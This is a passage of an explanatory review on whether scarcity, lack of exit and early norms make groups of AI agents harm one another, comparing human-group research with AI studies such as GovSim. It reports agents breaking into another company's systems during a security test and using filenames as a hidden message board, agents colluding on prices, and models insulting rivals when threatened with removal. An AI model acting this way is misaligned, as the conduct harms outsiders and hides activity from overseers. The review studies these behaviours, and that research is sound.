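# When groups of AI agents turn on each other: scarcity, no exit and early norms

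## What makes a group of AI agents corrosive

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, through software tools or messages, to complete a task. Companies and researchers now run many agents in shared environments, where the agents can deceive each other, take each other's resources and wreck each other's work. Research on human groups suggests that members treat each other worse when resources are scarce, when they can't leave, and when early bad behavior becomes the norm. The idea that these conditions affect agents the same way is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is strongest on scarcity and weakest on being unable to leave.

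The same agents can behave peacefully in one setting and badly in another. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models from four companies (Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4) debate open-ended research questions and social issues. In an ordinary debate, the models barely competed. In the other version, their instructions added that only one could win and that the loser would disappear from the platform. A language model then scored every answer for boasting, alarmist language, personal insults and flattery. The combined score rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on the research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on the social issues. Alarmist language and insults both increased, but the largest part of the rise came from boasting, which does little harm, so the score overstates how far the models turned on each other.

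### What an agent reads, and how agents meet

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software converts its output into an action such as running a command, the result comes back as text, and the loop starts again. The model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next action.

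The AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents work on common goals, is a good example of what an agent's context contains. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* lists the agent's identity, tools, current goal, recent group chat, memory file and a short history of its computer session. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, supplies the goal and the description of the tools. The chat records what others wrote. The memory file holds the agent's own notes, which it updates after every 40 actions and summarises when they grow too long.

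Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop doubts. During a sabotage game in the Village, a technical failure disabled one agent and the others voted it out. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real, but the vote stood, and one agent later recorded in its memory that the disabled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later dealings with that colleague would start from the note. In everything that follows, one agent's conduct reaches another in the same basic way, as a message, a note or a changed file, and it keeps having an effect for as long as some trace of it stays in the context.

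Few businesses connect their agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found that agents working for different employees mostly encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Coding tools also start small teams of worker agents under one coordinator. In an experiment for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers deliberately connected 45 agents through a common forum, gave each one a computer, and had them all look for flaws in the same 15 pieces of software.

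Agents can also share a limited resource without communicating. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many assistants calling one online service that caps requests. Each assistant that calls aggressively helps its own user and slows the service for everyone else. Something similar has already happened with automated crawlers, which knocked some small code-hosting sites offline while competing for training data.

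### What counts as corrosive

Here, a group is corrosive when interaction among its members makes them harm one another more often. Harm includes sabotage, theft, deception and abuse. An experimenter can count these acts per agent and per round, but counting them per opportunity is better because an agent with nine colleagues has more chances to cheat someone than an agent with one. The experimenter also needs a baseline, which is either the same agents working alone or the same group at the start.

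The baseline matters because a high count might only mean that the model behaves badly everywhere. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates behaviour that arises when one agent interacts with its tools or memory from behaviour that arises when agents communicate with, imitate and influence each other, and only the second kind can make a group corrosive.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an organisation of agents in different roles, both using the same model, on ten consulting briefs and two software jobs. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations met the business goals better, but their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points lower when cases where single agents refused the work were excluded. The agents in these organisations cooperated,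 and the harm in their proposals would have fallen on outsiders, such as a bank's customers, so the organisations were not corrosive.

The design carries over, except that a lone agent has no colleagues to steal from. An experimenter can instead place it next to an inactive colleague's files and see whether it leaves them alone. Comparing a group with its own opening rounds is easier but weaker. Supplies shrink and transcripts lengthen as a simulation goes on, so a rise in harm may not come from the interaction. *The Hunger Game Debate* has a related gap because it compares two groups under different instructions, which cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the models answering each other. A single model with the same warning might have boasted just as much.

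Collapse is the exhaustion of a shared resource or the death of a simulated population, and it can happen with or without hostility. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no means of coordinating, they flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. The agents were obstructing each other, but nothing in that account suggests that any of them was attacking another. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse of a shared energy stock as a coordination failure and measures it by the state of the stock. Hostility can also occur without collapse. In the simulated town of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents running on Gemini 3 Flash all survived while the count of crimes grew steadily, whereas ten running on GPT-5-mini all died with little violence.

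Agents that are simply bad at working together can also look from outside as if they are in conflict. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, paired a model trained on American driving rules with one trained on Indian rules, which call for yielding to the opposite side. The two models had the same aim, but they failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In the paper, "conflict" means any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that could have been better for some without being worse for others. This definition includes peacefully overfishing a lake, so it is much broader than "corrosive".

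Collusion benefits a group's members and harms outsiders. In a pricing game, Anthropic told between three and eight agents to maximise their individual profits, and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, at their customers' expense. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a more serious case. OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test used filenames as a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". Interaction may well have spread the misconduct, but the victim was outside the group. Anderson adds that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the agents influenced each other.

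Finally, one agent that steals at a steady rate can make total harm high, but the group is not corrosive if nobody else changes. It becomes corrosive when victims retaliate or bystanders copy the thief. Copying is at least plausible. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social platform where every user is an agent with a memory, and found that agents' behaviour shifted with exposure to others' behaviour. The agents also preferred similar agents, which makes influence harder to isolate. To rule out a single offender, an experimenter can remove it and check whether harm among the rest drops back to the baseline.

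### Two games

Much of the research uses two games in which agents can hurt each other by looking after themselves. Willis and colleagues give payoff formulas for both, and four players are enough to show how the games work.

In a public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose each of four players has one coin and the pot doubles. With $c$ contributors, each player receives $2c/4$ coins, and those who didn't contribute also keep their own coin.

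| Contributors among the other three | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping the coin pays half a coin more than contributing it, whatever the others do, because a player gets back only half of each coin they contribute. But if all four keep their coins, they end up with one each, when they could have had two if all had contributed. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

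A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone in the group can draw on and that overuse destroys, such as a fishery. Start with 16 fish and four players. A restrained player takes an eighth of the current stock and a greedy player takes a quarter. If $L$ fish remain, they grow to

$$L + 2L\left(1 - \frac{L}{16}\right),$$

up to a maximum of 16. Four restrained players take two fish each, eight remain, and the stock grows back to 16. This can go on forever. Four greedy players take four each, and there is no second round.

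In the case in between, one greedy player fishes alongside three restrained ones. The greedy player takes four fish in the first round, and the stock recovers only to 13.5. If everyone carries on this way, the stock keeps shrinking towards about seven. From the thirteenth round, the greedy player catches fewer than the two fish a round it would have caught if all four had shown restraint. By the end, the restrained players catch under one fish each per round. The damage builds up over time, unlike in the public goods game, where every round starts afresh.

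Neither game has to involve hostility. A player who empties the lake may have miscalculated or expected others to empty it first. To detect corrosion, an experimenter has to either look at behavior beyond the harvest itself, such as lying about catches or stealing from another player's store, or add actions to the game whose main effect is to hurt someone.

### Three conditions, and where the analogy strains

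Scarcity means a supply too small to meet what all members need or try to take. If scarcity makes a group corrosive, the same agents should harm each other more as the supply shrinks and less when it recovers. But *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents foraging in a simulated world, recorded the most aggression when food was plentiful, while moderate scarcity encouraged coordination. The relation between scarcity and harm may not be linear, or it may depend on whether working together produces more food.

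A member has exit if it can stop taking part without the others' consent and what it would lose by leaving is known. Without exit, the others can keep mistreating a member with no risk that it will leave. The hypothesis therefore predicts more harm in groups that nobody can leave, if supply and starting conduct are the same.

The remaining condition concerns norms, patterns of conduct that members follow because they see or expect others to follow them. If a bad start sets the norm, two groups that differ only in their first messages (the earliest that other members can read) should diverge in behavior. The difference should last after whatever provoked the bad start has gone, so a brief quarrel that fades would not be evidence of a norm.

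All three predictions come from research on people, and agents differ from people in ways that could weaken or strengthen each one. Agents do not get hungry. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents spend energy on every piece of text they generate and shut down at zero, but it calls this "survival" only by analogy. A shortage affects an agent through the text it reads and the goal it has. Shortages might still produce conflict that looks human, since models learn from human writing, but the mechanism would be different from need.

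Many agents are also copies of one model. When Anthropic started 30 copies together on a programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Copies that all try to use the same resource at once can create a shortage that a more varied group would have avoided. A complete simulation run with 30 copies also counts as only one observation, because the copies are not independent subjects.

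People remember a group's history, but agents' history is stored in transcripts and files that an operator can edit or erase, and deleting those might delete the norm. An experimenter can also restart the same group of agents from a saved point with one message changed, which is impossible with a human group. Exit is different too, because a person who quits may lose income and friends, while an agent that stops has no livelihood to lose and its operator can start another copy. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that punishments such as dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent with a temporary identity.

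Differences in the operator's instructions cause the most trouble for experiments. In *The Energy Society*, the main difference between the competitive and cooperative versions was whether the agents' stated goal was their own energy or the group's total. Agents with the group goal gave energy away to restart others, and sometimes shut down as a result. Under the selfish goal, they rarely chose direct sabotage but showed subtler signs of self-serving conduct. An agent that fights after its operator has told it to win may be obeying instructions more than reacting to scarcity. These causes are especially hard to separate in *The Hunger Game Debate*, because a warning of a few lines in the instructions announced a single prize, threatened removal and set a combative tone before any agent had spoken.

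## What scarcity does to human groups

Research on people separates two causes of hostility, competition and threat, that *The Hunger Game Debate* combined in one warning. If only one side can have something, the sides become rivals for it. A threat narrows people's attention and leaves fewer people making decisions, even when there is no rival behind it. Some evidence also suggests that living with shortage makes people more willing to harm others, even when they lose something by doing so. Each of these claims rests on its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

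### Rivalry for a prize

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif argued that relations between two groups depend mainly on their goals. If one group can succeed only when the other fails, hostility will develop even between people with no history of dislike. The best-known test of this idea, called realistic conflict theory, was a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes the camp almost hour by hour.

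The researchers chose healthy, well-adjusted boys of about eleven who didn't know each other and came from similar middle-class families. Posing as camp staff, they divided the boys into two groups and kept the groups apart at first. Each group hiked, camped and swam together, made a flag, chose a name (the Rattlers and the Eagles) and worked out who its leaders were.

The two groups then competed for four days in baseball, tug-of-war, tent pitching and other contests. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife. The day before the first game, an Eagle called Myers suggested making friends with the other boys, but just before the game started he called one of them "Dirty Shirt". For two days the boys still gave three cheers for the losers. But after losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the Rattlers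 burned the Eagles' flag, and staff had to break up fights. According to Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the boys also raided each other's cabins and dumped belongings on the floor.

Meanwhile, solidarity grew inside each team. Someone counting harmful acts within one team would have found few, even though there were many across the whole camp.

The researchers first tried to end the hostility by bringing the teams together for meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys just traded more insults. Giving the teams a series of problems that neither could solve alone worked better. The researchers staged a failure of the camp's drinking water, and the teams had to find the fault together. When a truck carrying their food stalled, both teams pulled it to get it started. When the camp said it couldn't afford to show a film, they worked out together how to get it. The improvement was slow, and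 the boys quarrelled again at their next meal after sharing tools to fix the water supply. By the bus ride home, though, they no longer sat by team, and the Rattlers spent their contest winnings on treats for everyone, as Damn Interesting's *Not Your Average Summer Camp* recounts.

The water failure was also a shortage, more serious than a shortage of pocket knives, but it brought the boys together because neither team could restore the water supply without the other's help.

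The staff did a lot to produce the hostility. Sherif and colleagues write that they used the events judged by staff to "juggle points" and keep the scores close. They also timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find their burnt flag. Perry (2014), who interviewed former campers and staff, adds in *The view from the boys* that the organisers picked athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive, and that staff ignored bullying and supplied matches for flag burning. (In the original account, one of the boys found the matches.) Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that the staff were a third group at the camps. The boys came up with many of the hostile acts themselves, so the rivalry was real. But the camp shows what rivalry does when the people in charge encourage it and don't intervene, which is a narrower result than the theory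 needs.

An earlier camp, in New York State in 1953, is a bigger problem for the theory. All the boys spent time together and made friends before the researchers split them into teams. The teams competed but remained good sports and helped each other. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, report that the experimenters eventually faked a raid on a cabin so that the boys would blame the other team. One staff member told Perry that colleagues had pulled down a tent for the same reason. The boys grew suspicious of the staff instead. One boy found a notebook full of observations, and Sherif ended the study.

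Platow and Hunter think the early friendships made the competition feel friendly. They also cite an independent replication by Tyerman and Spencer (1983) that had a similar result. Friendship may not be the whole explanation, because the 1953 boys also had a third party to be angry with. Either way, a prize that only one side can win doesn't reliably produce hostility.

### Threat and rigid control

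A shortage can also change how a group makes decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond similarly to threats. They take in less information, control passes to fewer people, and they fall back on the response they have practised most. A firm running out of money might leave decisions to two executives who repeat what worked in the last crisis. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company cutting jobs, define a threat as a situation in which people foresee harm to their vital interests, so a group can be under threat without having a rival.

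Staw and colleagues built their case from existing research rather than new data. More than forty years later, in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the work that followed and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

Even if the theory is right, we can infer little from it about hostility. A rigid group becomes hostile if its most practised response is to attack or blame someone, but a group used to sharing might go on sharing. Research on individuals also suggests considering scarcity's effects on attention and conduct separately. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, review evidence that scarcity fixes people's attention on the thing they lack and uses up mental capacity. People who are short of money may look only at an item's price and miss a discount.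 Yet Børsting, Elbæk and colleagues (2024) tracked both attention and dishonesty, and reported their finding in the title *Resource constraints lead to biased attention but decrease unethical behavior*.

### Paying to harm someone

Neither of these routes explains why someone would give up money just to make another person poorer. Economists study this with the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous players each decide whether to destroy some of the other's money. Doing so never earns the player anything, and in many versions it costs them money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people chose to destroy about 30% of the time.

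Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, ran the game with herders in southern Namibia. Their working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), gives the details. The 120 players came from two areas with the same ethnicity, language and religion and almost the same population density. One area produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and the other produced less than 100, mainly because of its soil. Each player received 10 Namibian dollars and could pay one dollar to destroy five of a partner's. They played once, and nobody learned who their partner was.

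| Players who destroyed their partner's money | Scarce area | Less scarce area |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 40% | 23.3% |
| Those who expected their partner to destroy theirs | 93% | 69% |
| Those who did not expect it | 22% | 7% |

Players in the scarce area were more willing to destroy whether or not they expected an attack, and the numbers don't suggest that they were more afraid of each other. Working back from the percentages, about 15 of the 60 players in the scarce area expected an attack, compared with about 16 of the 60 in the other area. The groups are small, though, and the bottom row of the table compares roughly ten people with three. Players also stated their expectations after deciding, so some may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their choice.

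Fear matters a great deal in other versions of the game. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and disable them. Nobody used this power when only one of the two had it, but the destruction rate was 77.8% when both did. In other experiments, between 11% and 16% of people destroyed money even when nobody could do the same to them, so spite probably plays a part too.

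The Namibian researchers compared two places and could not randomly assign people to live in a dry one. They make a good case that spiteful people had not simply moved there, since moving requires permission from local authorities and participants reported almost no migration. The difference also remained after they controlled for herd size, their measure of wealth. Jeon and Mago cite a similar finding by Saleh (2020) that Syrian refugees destroyed more of others' money if they lived in camp districts with fewer facilities.

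When the same herders played a public goods game, scarcity made no clear difference. Players in the scarce area contributed 47% of their money and the others 44.5%. Of the 38 people who had destroyed a partner's money, 37 contributed something. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when cooperation creates something to share, and worry about falling behind when it can't.

### Shortages that leave conduct unchanged or improve it

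Seasonal farming lets researchers observe the same people in lean and plentiful months. For *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism* (2019), Aksoy and Palma tested coffee farmers in an isolated Guatemalan village before the harvest, when incomes were low, and again during it. Aksoy told AgriLife Today (*Cheater, cheater*, 2019) that scarcity had no significant effect on how much the farmers cheated for their own benefit. The farmers favoured their own group less in the lean months than during the harvest. Civai and colleagues report the same pattern among Thai rice farmers. Their explanation is that insiders and outsiders in such places go through the same lean season and may all need help later.

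Bartoš (2018), in *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, followed 207 farmers in ten Afghan villages through a lean season and the following harvest. In one game, a farmer divided money with someone who had no say. In another, a third farmer could pay to punish an unfair division. The farmers shared about as much in both seasons, but in the lean season they punished unfairness less often and less heavily. Civai and colleagues interpret this as leniency from people who expect to need it themselves. Bartoš argues against that reading and suspects that village norms changed, because punishment varied much more with how hard the season had hit the village than with how hard it had hit the individual.

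Scarcity can also make people more careful with a common resource. Prediger and colleagues cite an experiment in which students took less from a shared stock when it was scarce, but they also cite one in which Colombian water users took more after severe shortages.

Research on disasters is also mixed. Civai and colleagues cite work showing that people help others more when an economic crisis threatens their finances, especially if they are empathetic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people hoarded and others donated. But Bartoš cites studies of famines in which sharing broke down altogether, and notes that a common Bengali word for famine literally means that alms are scarce. So behavior in ordinary lean seasons, which people expect and know will end, may be a poor guide to behavior when shortages threaten survival.

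### What separates the cases

No single experiment varied all the conditions that seem to matter, but comparing the studies suggests some of them. The clearest is whether people can relieve the shortage by working together. Civai and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 lockdowns in which people who mainly missed their freedom were less willing to cooperate in a public goods game or to stay home so that the lockdown would end sooner. People who mainly missed company were more willing, because cooperating would help bring back what they lacked. The same difference separated the knives at Robbers Cave, which only one group could win, from the water supply, which the groups restored together. How the resource is described may also matter. Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell almost to zero when Müller and colleagues (2022) described the money as the group's common property.

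Who gets blamed also matters. The Robbers Cave staff blamed the water failure on "vandals", according to Age of the Sage, so neither team had reason to accuse the other. In rural Tanzania, killings of elderly women as witches increased after droughts and floods, and the killers were usually relatives. Prediger and colleagues, who cite research on these killings, add that the killers did not have to fear social exclusion. People can also blame those who did not cause the problem. In an experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, workers left unpaid by a discriminatory rule destroyed the earnings of co-workers who had no part in the rule.

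The effect of rules is harder to assess. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that people who share a resource start making rules for it only after they have experienced scarcity, which would make some shortage useful. In the Namibian study, local authorities controlled access to grazing in both areas, and people in both cooperated about equally. The areas differed in an anonymous game, where those rules couldn't apply. In another experiment in rural Namibia, by Vorlaufer (2019), 29.8% of players destroyed money when only the experimenters could identify them, compared with 15.8% when they had to tell an experimenter their decision in person. Being answerable to someone seems to restrain people, but someone has to be willing to enforce the rules, and the Afghan farmers became less willing to do that when food was short.

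## AI agents sharing a limited resource

Groups of AI agents have repeatedly used up or overloaded resources they could have shared. Older models often misjudged how much they could safely take. Newer models make that mistake less often, but copies of the same model given the same information tend to make the same choice at the same time, which can overload one resource and leave another idle. Most of these groups showed no clear hostility, though many of the experiments gave agents no way to hurt each other except by taking too much.

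### A lake that refills

Research on this usually starts with GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, the software carries out all five choices at once, and everyone sees what the others took. The agents then discuss the results in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons, and a group survives if it gets through 12 months. The instructions explain these rules without encouraging generosity or greed. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture for sheep or a river that factories pollute.

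The doubling determines how much the group can safely take. If the lake holds $h$ tons and the agents catch $x$ tons between them, the $h - x$ tons they leave become $2(h - x)$. The stock holds steady or grows as long as

$$2(h - x) \ge h, \quad \text{which means} \quad x \le \frac{h}{2}.$$

Five agents can take 50 tons a month, or ten tons each, from a full lake forever. Taking slightly more does damage that builds up, because the extra fish caught one month can't breed for the next. The table shows the stock at the start of each month when four agents take ten tons each, the fifth takes more, and none of them changes its catch.

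| Month | Fifth agent takes 11 tons | Fifth agent takes 15 tons | Fifth agent takes 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 94 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 86 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one agent takes one extra ton a month, the lake is empty in the sixth month. In the earlier example with 16 fish, the greedy player took a share of whatever was left, so its catch shrank with the stock and the lake never ran dry. Fixed catches don't shrink as the stock falls. The other agents can save the lake by taking less. If one agent insists on 20 tons a month, the other four can take only 7.5 tons each.

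### Why the early groups failed

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in a game where groups of AI agents shared a limited resource, and most groups emptied it. They ran each model five times in every version of the game. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Many smaller models emptied the resource in the first month.

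Miscalculation seems a more likely explanation for those early collapses than hostility, because the first harvest takes place before the agents have spoken or seen each other act, so they have nothing to retaliate against. Piatti and colleagues also gave each model 150 problems in which it chose a harvest on its own, and even the best models picked a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Scores on these problems accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that bad arithmetic caused the collapses.

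More direct evidence comes from a test of universalization, which in moral philosophy means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. The researchers added a sentence to the agents' memories saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The sentence also included the sustainable limit, so it may have helped by saving the agents a calculation rather than by making them think morally. Either way, it helped agents that were willing to preserve the resource, though an agent that wanted to hurt the others could have used the same number to work out how to do so.

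Talking also helped, as overuse rose by 22% when the researchers removed the discussions for the four most successful models. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Negotiation made up 54% of what they wrote and sharing information 45%. The remaining 1% was excuses and punishment, so there was little open conflict. Agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject. GPT-4-turbo classified what the agents wrote, and a human checker agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time.

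Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. Because the researchers told the newcomer to be selfish, the experiment tests how well a group copes with a selfish member, not whether scarcity makes agents selfish.

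### What the replications found

Results soon improved with newer models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full 12 months every time. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The reported catches imply that each of its five agents took exactly 20 tons, which divided the lake equally but left no fish to breed. With the universalization sentence in their memories, agents running on the same model each took ten tons a month for the whole year.

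GPT-4o agents made the opposite mistake and caught too little. Their groups survived, but each agent took only about six tons a month, around 40% less than it safely could have. Adding the same sentence about everyone's harvest raised their catch almost to the maximum. Greed does not easily explain either result.

The models' behavior also depended on how the game was described. Curvo and colleagues reversed the game, so that agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before it became unlivable. The mathematics stayed the same, yet most of the models that had failed at fishing succeeded at this, including GPT-4o-mini. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that their training data contains many examples of people sharing chores. People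 in the money-destruction experiments were also sensitive to how a resource was described.

In groups that mixed models, survival depended heavily on the first harvest. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much at the start, then reduced its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the group survived the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived. With three or four, the agents emptied the lake almost at once, leaving nothing to negotiate over. Four GPT-4-turbo agents also persuaded a single GPT-4o-mini agent to cut back, but those groups still collapsed after about four months.

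A second replication supports the same conclusion. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained to reason before answering did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Older models benefited a lot from a stated limit, while newer ones could work with vaguer guidance. We would expect this pattern if miscalculation caused most of the early failures. Both replications used few runs and models that are now old. Better results in a game with clearly stated rules also don't guarantee good results in a game without them.

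### Fishing without the rules

GovSim agents know exactly how their lake works, so a capable model may recall the standard solution from its training. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper. Their agents choose how hard to fish, and the catch depends on their effort and the remaining stock. The agents aren't given a formula or a table of payoffs, so they have to learn from the results of their choices.

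Each agent uses a fixed amount of food every round. A run ends if the stock collapses or any agent starves, so fishing too little can be as dangerous as fishing too much. After the harvest, each agent can give up some of its own resources to punish another, and it sees how some of the others are doing. At the end of the round, the agents propose rules in plain language and vote for one, and everyone reads the winning rule before fishing again.

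The researchers tested seven models with slow and fast fish regrowth, running each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds. They gave some groups altruistic beliefs at the start, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and gave others selfish ones. When fish regrew slowly, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, while groups of smaller models collapsed early either way. When fish regrew quickly, groups of smaller models often lasted longer if they started with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in these conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

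To find out what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about successful neighbours, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted 17.6, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1. The average across all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for groups that had both. Voting on a shared rule therefore made the most difference, and information about successful neighbours didn't help on average. This is probably because, while the fish last, the most successful agent may be the one taking too many. Others then copy it, so overuse can spread without any agent wishing to harm another.

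The vote helped some models more than others. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. It's also unclear how much punishment contributed, because the researchers didn't compare language models with and without it. They did so only in a separate simulation of simple rule-following programs, where cooperation declined faster without punishment. Experiments that let agents choose between groups with and without punishment examine its effects more directly.

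### When the supply doesn't run down

Many resources that AI agents share have a fixed capacity and don't need to regrow. A wireless channel that is overloaded now can work normally a minute later. Agents sharing such a resource have to guess what the others are about to do, rather than calculate a long-term harvest. Economists call the standard version the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that people enjoy only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone goes because they expect it to be quiet, it will be crowded.

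*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies $N = 7$ agents sharing a resource that can handle $C$ requests per round. Each agent either requests access or holds back. If $C$ or fewer agents request access, each of them gains a point and each of the others loses one. If more than $C$ do, the resource overloads and the scores are reversed.

An agent's language model has a narrow job in this experiment. It reads the number of requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. Outside software, which knows the capacity, converts this prediction into a probability $f$ that demand will fit. Each agent also has a disposition $p$ between 0 and 1, and the software makes it request access with probability

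$$pf + (1 - p)(1 - f).$$

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that demand will fit. An agent with $p = 1$ follows the forecast and requests access 70% of the time, while an agent with $p = 0$ does the opposite and requests it 30% of the time. In the more advanced versions, agents change their dispositions after seeing how they scored, and in the most advanced they also form factions with agents of similar disposition.

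Johnson's simplest version involves no forecasting at all. Each agent requests access at random with probability $C/N$, so that average demand matches capacity. With seven agents and a capacity of two, that probability is $2/7$. The resource is safe when zero, one or two agents ask for it, so the chance of overload is

$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^7 - 7\left(\frac{2}{7}\right)\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^6 - 21\left(\frac{2}{7}\right)^2\left(\frac{5}{7}\right)^5 \approx 0.32.$$

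Random requests therefore overload the resource about 32% of the time. When capacity was well below half the number of agents, none of the more sophisticated versions did better. The worst version used identical models that adjusted after each round, so all seven agents could switch to the same choice at once. When capacity was well above half, the agents with different models and adjustable dispositions did best and almost never overloaded the resource. This crossover occurred near $C/N = 0.5$, and Johnson also found it with 11 and 15 agents.

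The sophisticated agents began to do better than random ones when the resource could serve four agents at once, and the size of the factions explains why. Seven agents usually settled into two opposing factions of three, plus one loner. Members of a faction have similar tendencies, so they tend to request access together while the opposing faction holds back. Their three requests overload a resource with a capacity of two. A capacity of three is just enough if nobody else asks, and a capacity of four also leaves room for the loner.

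The paper compares these factions to the warring boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but under scarcity they reduced overload, by about 12 percentage points in one comparison. Splitting the agents into opposing groups kept larger blocs from acting together, which limited swings in demand. In another comparison, where capacity was plentiful, the split raised overload by about nine points.

This experiment isn't good evidence of hostility, because the agents couldn't attack or even recognise an enemy, and an outside rule sorted them into factions by disposition. Johnson acknowledges that nobody knows whether agents would form such factions by themselves. The models were also small, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices such as cars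 and medical monitors, which may have to run a model without a reliable internet connection. That is a fair defence of the design, but experiments on such small models provide limited evidence about larger agents.

The claim that some individuals profited from the chaos also needs qualification. With a capacity of one, agents in one faction won 84.2% of the time, while the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so in most of these wins the agent must have scored points without getting the resource. The coin-flipping agents also had an advantage, because the designer had built the right odds into them.

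### Larger models asking too often

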